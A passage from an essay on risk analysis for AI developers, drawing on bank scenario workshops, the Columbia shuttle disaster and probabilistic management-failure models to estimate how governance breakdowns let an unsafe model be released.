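The oil company Shell is a better example. Its internal auditors warned twice that linking bonuses to the size of its oil reserves could lead people to exaggerate the reserves. The auditors reported the problem to senior executives, who did not act on it. Shell ended the link only after a scandal revealed that it had overstated its reserves by about 23%. The "ceiling" may therefore reflect executives not acting on warnings as often as employees not raising them.

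Regulators have tried to address part of the problem through reporting lines. In its guidance, the FDIC (2024), an American bank regulator, expresses particular concern about operational risk staff who report to someone who is also a source of that risk, and gives the chief financial officer as a possible example. A head of safety who reports to the executive responsible for launching models would be in a similar position.

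A study that looks only at failures cannot establish what causes them. Finding that 15 out of 18 ruined companies had a domineering chief executive would mean little if 15 out of 18 successful companies had one too. Atkins and colleagues accepted that their 23 events may be too few for firm conclusions and too different to compare. They tested their categories only on the cases they had drawn them from. Their call for risk managers to have higher status suited the association that commissioned the work, though that does not make it wrong.

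*Roads to Ruin* shows that failures at the top have happened in many industries, which is enough to make a scenario about one realistic. Because it covers only failures, it does not show how common such failures are or whether stronger risk managers would have prevented them. A follow-up, *Roads to Resilience* (2014), looked at organisations that cope well and recommended trust and open communication as ways to avoid the glass ceiling. It covers only successes, so it does not show whether companies that failed had the same practices. A fair test would compare similar companies that did and did not give their risk staff a route to the board.

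### What people leave out of a workshop

A junior risk manager may know that the head of trading ignores limits. If the head of trading is at the same table and has a say in her promotion, she will probably suggest a scenario about a computer failure. This is a form of motivational bias, which occurs when people have an interest in the result. Only 14 of the 42 banks in the 2008 survey explicitly addressed it, and no other bias did much better:

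| Bias | How it distorts a scenario | Banks that addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | People draw firm conclusions from a few cases and underestimate the risk | 17 of 42 |
| Motivational | People shade an estimate towards the answer that suits them | 14 of 42 |
| Availability | Recent or familiar events seem more likely than they are | 13 of 42 |
| Anchoring | Estimates stay too close to the first number that people see | 11 of 42 |
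| Partition dependence | The choice of boxes on a form influences the answer | 11 of 42 |

People may also worry about who will read the scenario later. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen learned from a US investigation that most of the evidence against it had come from its own files. When investigators turned to Enron, an Andersen client, Andersen staff in several offices shredded documents. A scenario that describes a chief executive ignoring safety advice could be damaging in court if the event then happened, so a company's lawyers may prefer that nobody write it.

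Cases from other companies let people discuss a bad boss without accusing their own. They have sometimes helped organisations prepare. Atkins and colleagues think the recent run on Northern Rock strongly influenced how Société Générale protected itself from a run after Kerviel's losses came to light. But the bank had not taken enough notice of earlier rogue traders. Credit Suisse failed to learn even from its own experience. After the Malachite loss, its auditors found that standard scenarios missed the particular risks of individual clients. The bank then looked for similar clients in the department that had dealt with Malachite and found none, but Archegos was a client of a different department. People who use an outside case in a workshop should therefore ask where in the whole company something similar could happen.

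Anonymous estimates offer more protection. Each participant writes down a frequency before the discussion, and the organiser shows the group the range without names. If four people expect a rogue trader about once a century and the fifth says once in 500 years, the group can ask for reasons without knowing who gave which estimate. Only one bank in the survey used voting of any kind. The Basel Committee counted the banks that addressed each bias but did not measure whether their estimates improved, so the argument for anonymity rests mainly on common sense. In a small team, people may still recognise one another's opinions.

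An external facilitator does not depend on anyone in the room for promotion, but the company still pays them, and an outsider may not know what to ask. Paul, Weiss obtained a great deal of candid information about Archegos, but it had the board's authority and came in after a loss that nobody could deny. A facilitator who arrives before anything has gone wrong has a harder job. Auditors who review only finished scenarios are in an even worse position, because they cannot see what the participants chose to leave out.

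If a regulator sets the scenario, nobody at the company has to take responsibility for suggesting it. The PRA already publishes two scenarios that smaller banks can use, as Katalysys' *The 2025 ICAAP Scenarios* (2025) describes. One has rising interest rates and the other falling rates, so neither requires a bank to consider its own management. Standard scenarios can also miss the danger in a particular client, as the ones Credit Suisse applied to all its clients did with Archegos. The proposed Scenario Response Registry for AI would face the same difficulty.

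The most promising arrangement combines two of these remedies. A regulator could require a scenario in which a senior executive overrules a safety warning, and employees could anonymously supply the details that fit the scenario to their company. No bank appears to have tested this combination, so a regulator should try it with a few companies first.

### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

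Banks have far more experience of loss than AI developers do. In the 2008 exercise, 119 banks reported 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion. AI developers have had a few serious incidents and no catastrophe, so they cannot calculate that an event happens once in 186 years. If a workshop produces such a number anyway, managers may trust it too much. A developer would do better to rank its scenarios and record what would make each one more likely.

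The difference is smaller for the worst events. The 20 largest of those 10.6 million losses accounted for 29.5% of the total amount lost, so banks know much more about clerical errors than about ruinous losses. The typical bank's scenarios implied a loss above €194 million only once in a thousand years. Credit Suisse lost more than 20 times that amount on Archegos. It was much larger than the typical participant, and Basel's capital rules could treat such a loss as a credit loss instead of an operational one, but the gap is still a reason to be cautious about estimates of rare disasters.

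Banks' losses also have limits. Shareholders cannot lose more than they invested, and governments can cover much of the rest, as the United States did when it made $182 billion available to rescue the insurer AIG. If a developer's model helped someone start a pandemic, no government could reverse the deaths. The calculation that justified hiring more supervisors is unreliable for harms this large. With enough deaths, even a tiny probability would justify almost any expense, and a manager could avoid the expense by arguing that the probability was even smaller. A reverse stress test avoids some of this problem because the developer can decide which outcomes it will not accept, then check whether one person's failure could cause any of them.

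AI developers can still start building the records they lack. The Basel rules required banks to learn from other banks' losses, using public or pooled industry data. Developers could likewise pool records of their near misses, including each time an executive overruled safety advice or staff changed a test after a model failed it. They could also record how long each problem went unresolved, as Credit Suisse's auditors did with its limits.

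## Estimating the effect of management failure, from the Space Shuttle to a model release

Like AI developers today, NASA faced a serious risk with few accidents on record. It had flown the Space Shuttle only a few dozen times by 1990, but that year two engineers, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck, estimated the probability of losing a shuttle to heat shield failure. They traced part of the risk to the pay and deadlines of the technicians who glued on the shield's tiles. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth with a damaged heat shield, killing all seven astronauts. The investigators blamed both the damage and NASA's management.

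### Columbia's engineers and the launch schedule

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris. But foam came off on most flights and the shuttles kept landing, so managers gradually came to see foam loss as a repair job between missions, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Foam had broken away from the same part of the tank on about one flight in ten.

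Foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank again in October 2002, two flights before Columbia's final one. NASA's photo analysts wanted to classify the loss as an anomaly, which would have required NASA to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers had classified every earlier loss they knew of from the same part of the tank that way. This time they asked only for an explanation, and they let the deadline slip until after two more flights.

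NASA was then trying to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a schedule. The date was realistic when managers chose it in 2001, but after a series of delays, meeting it required ten launches in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date, and the managers skipped or postponed some tests they had previously called requirements.

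Senior managers told the investigators that there was no undue schedule pressure. The workforce said there was, and the investigators believed them. The investigators were more cautious about whether the pressure affected decisions, writing that the schedule "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the two foam strikes.

During the flight, engineers asked three times for military photographs of the damaged wing. One manager had begun to arrange them when Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had the effort stopped. Managers wanted to know who had asked for the pictures and whether they were "mandatory". So the engineers had to prove that the damage was dangerous before they could get the photographs they needed to prove it, whereas NASA normally expected its staff to prove that a flight was safe.

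The engineers made mistakes too. They estimated the damage with a program that NASA had tested on debris of up to three cubic inches, although the foam was about 400 times larger. When the program predicted a hole deeper than the tile, they discounted the result because the program usually overestimated damage. Several of them agreed on 27 January that there was no safety problem, even though most still wanted the pictures. Some later told the investigators that they had feared ridicule if they pressed their doubts. NASA's safety representatives attended the meetings but asked few questions.

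The commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger had warned NASA about this. It found that NASA had made a contractor prove that a launch was unsafe, and it recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003). Reviewers quoted by SpaceRef thought NASA repeated the error after the Columbia accident, when its leaders worked through 15 recommendations for returning to flight and neglected the organisational problems behind them. An AI developer that appoints a head of safety after an incident should check what that person has the authority to stop.

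### Tiles, glue and technicians' pay

NASA invited Paté-Cornell to study the shuttle's risks after the Challenger accident. She set aside the rubber seals that had caused it because she expected NASA to work on those anyway. "Let's try to get the next one," she told Stanford News. Scenario writers at an AI developer could likewise look beyond the company's most recent incident.

She and Fischbeck used data from the first 33 flights. Paté-Cornell, in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, lists what they needed to know about each tile: how much heat it faced, how strongly the air pulled at it, how often debris hit it, and what equipment lay beneath it. They then divided the shuttle's surface into zones. For each zone they estimated four probabilities, which they describe in *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*:

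- A tile comes off, because debris hits it or because the glue is weak.
- Neighbouring tiles follow.
- Hot gas burns through the exposed patch.
- The heat destroys something the shuttle cannot fly without.

Combining these chains across the zones gave a chance of about 1 in 1,000 per flight that tile failure would destroy the shuttle. Debris accounted for about 40% of this risk, and other causes of loose tiles for about 60%. Roughly 15% of the tiles carried 85% of the risk, so the average tile in that group contributed about 32 times as much risk as the average tile elsewhere.

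Paté-Cornell also talked to the tile technicians. They earned slightly less than other technicians, so experienced people left for better jobs. They were under pressure to finish quickly, and at least one had started spitting into the glue to make it set faster, which could weaken the bond later. A badly glued tile could pass the standard pull test and still come off in flight. Low pay and haste could raise the first probability in the chain. As a hypothetical example, if better management had halved the 60% of the risk that did not come from debris, the overall risk would have fallen by 30%, to about 1 in 1,430.

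NASA raised the technicians' wages, and staff at the Kennedy Space Center used a map of the most critical tiles to decide which to inspect first. But managers at the Johnson Space Center, who set the maintenance procedures, decided that the study did not justify changing them. NASA also thought the estimated risk was too high and asked a contractor to redo the calculation. The contractor counted tiles that had come off in flight instead of tiles with weak glue. Only one had come off in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000, even though the tiles were no safer. Then two more tiles came off and the estimate returned to about 1 in 1,000.

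The study did not predict the Columbia accident exactly. It warned about foam hitting the tiles, but the foam seems to have first struck the wing's leading edge, which is made of a different material that Paté-Cornell had mostly left out of her analysis. The day after the accident, NASA had to ask her for a copy of the report because it had lost its own.

### From management to action to failure

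The same reasoning can apply to other technologies. Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996), in *The SAM Framework*, set out a general method called System-Action-Management. An analyst first models how the physical system can fail, then adds the actions that make failure more or less likely, and finally the management conditions that influence those actions. These include incentives, training, procedures and the way a company selects its staff. In symbols, the calculation can take this form:

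P(F) = Σₘ P(m) × [Σₐ P(a | m) × P(F | a)]

- F is the failure, such as the loss of a shuttle, and P(F) is its probability.
- m is a state of management, such as "the technicians are rushed", and P(m) is the probability of that state.
- a is what people do, such as gluing a tile badly, and P(a | m) is the probability that they do it when management is in state m.
- P(F | a) is the probability of failure after people have acted in that way.
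- Σ means adding up the results for every state of management or every action.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that technicians are rushed before 30% of flights. They leave a critical tile badly glued 40% of the time when rushed and 10% of the time otherwise. The chance of losing the shuttle is 1 in 500 with a badly glued tile and 1 in 2,000 without one. The risk is 0.11% for a rushed flight and 0.065% for an unrushed one, or 0.0785% on average. Ending the rush would cut the average risk by 17% without any change to the tiles.

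A management decision can affect several steps in an accident at once. In an example from the National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a ship loses its engine and drifts aground. The maintenance budget affects whether the engine fails, and the company's hiring and training affect whether the crew can control the drift. If the owner is short of money and cuts back on maintenance as well as hiring and training, the two failures are no longer independent.

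Murphy and Paté-Cornell offer three models of how someone decides what to do. An AI developer's head of testing, for instance, might weigh all the consequences of refusing to approve a model. She might instead have too little time for that and settle for the first option that seems acceptable, or she might follow a rule. The company would have to change her incentives in the first case, give her more time or information in the second, and rewrite the rule in the third. A fourth model covers people who form the right intention but fail to carry it out, for example by objecting after the deadline.

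The 1996 paper demonstrates the method on a hypothetical case of transporting hazardous materials, so it shows how to do the calculation but not how accurate the answers are. A companion paper, *Human and management factors in probabilistic risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell and Murphy, 1996), draws on three applied studies, including one of the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster.

The National Academies also warned against the common shortcut of assuming that human error causes a fixed share of risk. A study of oil shipping in Alaska had assumed from the start that this share was 80%. Almost any failure involves a human decision if the analyst looks back far enough, and the share varies greatly between systems. For the same reasons, a claim that most AI disasters would be governance failures is of little use to a company until someone specifies who would make which decision, and which safeguard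 would fail as a result.

### Finding failures without probabilities

System-theoretic process analysis, one of the ten methods that Koessler and Schuett proposed to AI companies, does not require probabilities. Nancy Leveson, one of its creators, argues that traditional methods look for a chain of failures and can miss slower changes. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) writes that an organisation can move into a high-risk state "without any particular decision to do so", through a series of small adaptations. NASA's growing tolerance of foam is an example.

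*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes four steps. First, the analysts decide which losses to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. Second, they draw a diagram of who controls what, including the orders that go down and the information that comes back. Third, they ask how each order could be unsafe. Fourth, they work out how each unsafe order could come about and write a requirement to prevent it. In the Columbia case, the managers controlled the mission and believed that foam was harmless, and the missing photographs were the information that might have corrected them.

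The third step consists of four questions. Here they are applied to an order to halt the release of an unsafe model:

| Question | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Is the order missing? | The head of safety and the chief executive each think that the other has to give it |
| Is it wrong? | The company withdraws the new model, and customers return to an older one with a worse flaw |
| Is it mistimed? | The order comes after customers have built the model into their own products, or before the security team has saved the logs it needs |
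| Does it stop too soon or continue too long? | The company resumes the release before anyone understands the fault, or keeps the model off the market for months after repairing it, so that managers hesitate to order the next halt |

The analysts then describe each danger in full. For example, the chief executive might lift the halt while testers are still investigating, which would let the public use an unsafe model. She might do this because her dashboard shows that the service is working again, even though it doesn't measure whether the model is safe. OpenAI resumed its evaluations in July 2026 in similar circumstances. A suitable requirement would bar anyone from lifting a halt until the testers have explained the cause in writing.

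This analysis can uncover problems that a list of broken safeguards would miss. For example, a halt can drive customers to a more dangerous model without anyone breaking a rule. However, even ten orders produce 40 questions, many with several answers, and the method does not show which answers deserve the most money. Rismani and colleagues found that the steps worked for three AI systems, which predicted infections in premature babies, set insulin doses and generated images. This is evidence that the method is usable for AI, but they assessed their own analyses, and it remains unclear whether the method reduces accidents. Koessler and Schuett "encouraged" AI companies to use it, a weaker endorsement than they gave scenario analysis.

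### Four signatures on an unsafe model

A company can use probabilities to decide which of these failures matter most. Suppose it cannot release a model without the signatures of the head of testing, the chair of the advisory group, the chief executive and the board's safety committee. Any of them can refuse. If the model is unsafe, each signature is a safeguard that has failed. All the numbers in this example are invented:

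| Who signs | Chance of signing for an unsafe model, normally | Chance during a governance breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Head of testing | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chair of the advisory group | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Chief executive | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Board's safety committee | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If the four normally decide independently, the chance that they all sign is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0018, or 0.18%.

In a breakdown, testers have less time, the chief executive has staked her reputation on the launch, and the committee hears only from her. The chance that all four sign becomes

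0.5 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.266, or 26.6%.

If there is a 5% chance of a breakdown, the total is

0.95 × 0.0018 + 0.05 × 0.266 = 0.0150, or about 1.5%.

This calculation uses the System-Action-Management formula with two states of management. The total is about eight times the original 0.18%, and nearly 90% of it comes from the breakdown. If the company halves the chance of a breakdown to 2.5%, the total falls to about 0.84%.

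An analyst who studied each signature separately would underestimate the chance that all four people sign for an unsafe model. Averaged over good times and bad, they sign for one 12%, 22.5%, 33.25% and 32.5% of the time, and multiplying these figures gives 0.29%, about a fifth of the correct answer. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, gives the rule that avoids this mistake, which is to multiply the probability of the first event by the probability of the second given the first. Her examples of a common cause include a coup d'état, which affects every party competing for power.

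The example also helps to compare remedies. Suppose the company adds an automatic check that normally misses only 1% of unsafe models, but the chief executive can switch it off, so it misses 95% of them when management breaks down. The total risk falls from 1.5% to 1.27%. If the company instead used an outside evaluator who misses 30% of unsafe models whether or not management has broken down, the total risk would fall to 0.45%. The evaluator reduces risk more, despite missing more unsafe models in normal conditions, because the chief executive cannot disable it.

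The 5% has to be the chance of a breakdown when the model is unsafe, which may be higher than the chance for an average release. A race with a competitor could make the company train a riskier model and make its leaders less willing to delay it. A developer that counted breakdowns across all its launches, including routine updates, could therefore underestimate the danger.

### Which conclusions survive different numbers?

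Critics may object, with good reason, that a figure such as 1.5% looks scientific but comes from guesses. French and colleagues (2009) concluded in *Human Reliability Analysis* that no method yet combined everything researchers knew about individuals, teams and organisations into one risk estimate. NASA's contractor changed its estimate by a factor of three when it counted a different kind of evidence. An AI developer could also change its estimate by counting catastrophic releases, of which it has had none, instead of the times an executive overruled a tester.

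Paté-Cornell replies that words have their own problems. People who call two risks "small" cannot compare them, and may not notice that both depend on the same event. She accepts that probabilities must often rest on expert judgement, and that experts may favour the answer they want. Her argument is convincing as a reason to calculate, but it does not make the inputs accurate. The sensible response is to change them and see what happens:

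| Chance of a breakdown | Chance that everyone signs | Share due to the breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44% | 60% |
| 2.5% | 0.84% | 79% |
| 5% | 1.50% | 89% |
| 10% | 2.82% | 94% |

The total varies more than sixfold, so 1.5% is not a reliable estimate of the risk of a bad release. But the breakdown accounts for more than half of the risk in every row, and would do so as long as its probability stayed above about 0.7%.

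This second result depends on how much damage the breakdown does. If it doubles each person's chance of signing, the total risk with a 5% chance of a breakdown is 0.32%, and slightly less than half of that comes from the breakdown. If it affects only the head of testing, the total is 0.22%, barely more than without any breakdown. The better remedy can also change. With the original numbers, halving the chance of a breakdown cuts the risk by 44%, while halving the head of testing's normal error rate cuts it by only 6%. If the breakdown doubles each person's chance of signing, the cuts are 21% and 27%.

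Under all these changes, multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates still underestimates the risk whenever a breakdown weakens several of them together. A company can act on this without relying on any particular figure. It can find out how many of its safeguards one person could weaken and move at least one of them out of that person's control.

Better records would improve the inputs to such an estimate. Paté-Cornell describes an Australian system in which anaesthetists report problems anonymously after an operation. Of the first 1,000 reports, 80 described a disconnected breathing circuit. Researchers assumed staff reported about one case in ten, and estimated disconnections happened in about 7 of every 10,000 operations. If staff had reported one case in five, the true rate would be half that. A developer could collect anonymous reports from people who felt pressured to approve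 a model, and publish its assumption about how many did not report it.

A company's leaders may also stop the risk analysis if they dislike the result. Jones, a NASA engineer, writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that NASA's managers did this during the Apollo programme because the predicted risk of another fatal accident was so alarming. He argues that the shuttle's designers consequently accepted risks they did not understand. A developer could reduce this danger by having its risk analysts report to the board and allowing only the board to end their work.

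### Working back from a release that everyone signed

The outlines drawn from events at OpenAI and Anthropic each fit into five lines, but a full scenario has to explain how one event led to the next. This scenario is a reverse stress test that starts from an invented outcome, in which a company released an unsafe model after getting every required signature.

The board's safety committee signed because the paper it received the night before listed no open problems. The chief executive had written the paper's covering note and had relied on the advisory group, which had read in a two-page summary that tests had found "no confirmed danger". That was accurate, but the acting head of testing had left out that the only completed test was inconclusive. She had signed because the company's rules allowed a longer study only after a clearly bad result, which she did not have.

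She was in that position because the permanent head of testing had left and the launch date was already fixed. Months earlier, managers had also decided that a dangerous answer from the previous model could wait for an explanation. Told forwards, the story looks like this:

| Time | What happens | What someone could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks before launch | The chief executive promises investors the model by 1 June | Management reports start with the number of days left |
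| 14 weeks before | The head of testing leaves, and two of the five biology testers move to a product team | The deputy takes over, and nobody can stand in for her |
| 9 weeks before | A customer gets dangerous advice from the previous model, and managers postpone the investigation until after the launch | The company used to investigate such cases before its next release |
| 3 weeks before | A quick biology test gives an unclear result, and a tester asks for a four-week study with human experts | The study would end after the launch date |
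| 2 weeks before | A manager asks whether the study is mandatory, and the tester has to admit that it is not | Testers must prove that a model is dangerous before they can examine it properly |
| 9 days before | The acting head of testing and the chair of the advisory group sign | Nobody on the advisory group asks for the full results |
| 2 days before | The chief executive signs | She asks whether the launch is on time, but not what the tests left uncertain |
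| The night before | The committee gets a four-page paper at nine o'clock, and its members approve the release by email | Not one of them asks a question |
| 12 days after | An outside biologist shows that the model gives novices real help with a pathogen | The tester's request for a longer study is still in her manager's inbox |

Nobody in this story lies or breaks a rule. A better filter might have prevented the harm, but so might a rule against releasing a model while a test result is unclear. That rule would put the burden of proof back on the people who want to launch. It would also delay some safe models, so the company should decide in advance how long a tester can hold up a release without further evidence.

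The company also needs a way to find out whether each signature still protects anyone:

| Who signs | Evidence that the safeguard still works |
|---|---|
| Head of testing | Testers find a flaw that a colleague has secretly planted in a model, and the company has moved a launch because a test needed more time |
| Advisory group | Members have read full results as well as summaries, and the minutes record their disagreements |
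| Chief executive | She has accepted an expensive delay when nobody outside the company knew about the problem |
| Board's safety committee | Testers have briefed it without their managers present, and it has sent back at least one release for more work |

A long run of approvals is only weak evidence that a release committee is failing. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe, and a sound committee refuses 70% of unsafe models and approves every safe one. It would approve 20 models in a row 23% of the time. A bad committee that refuses only 20% of unsafe models would approve 20 in a row 67% of the time. Twenty straight approvals are therefore about three times as likely from the bad committee, which is enough to justify a closer look.

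The company could learn more from planted cases. An outside organiser could give the committee five realistic files on unsafe models, mixed with files on safe ones. A sound committee would approve all five unsafe models 0.24% of the time, while a committee in a breakdown would do so 33% of the time. If the company initially put the probability of a breakdown at 5%, five wrong approvals should raise it to about 88%. This assumes that the members judge each file independently and do not realise they are being tested. The organiser should also send some of the files during a real launch week, because a committee that is careful in a quiet month may still approve unsafe models the night before a release.
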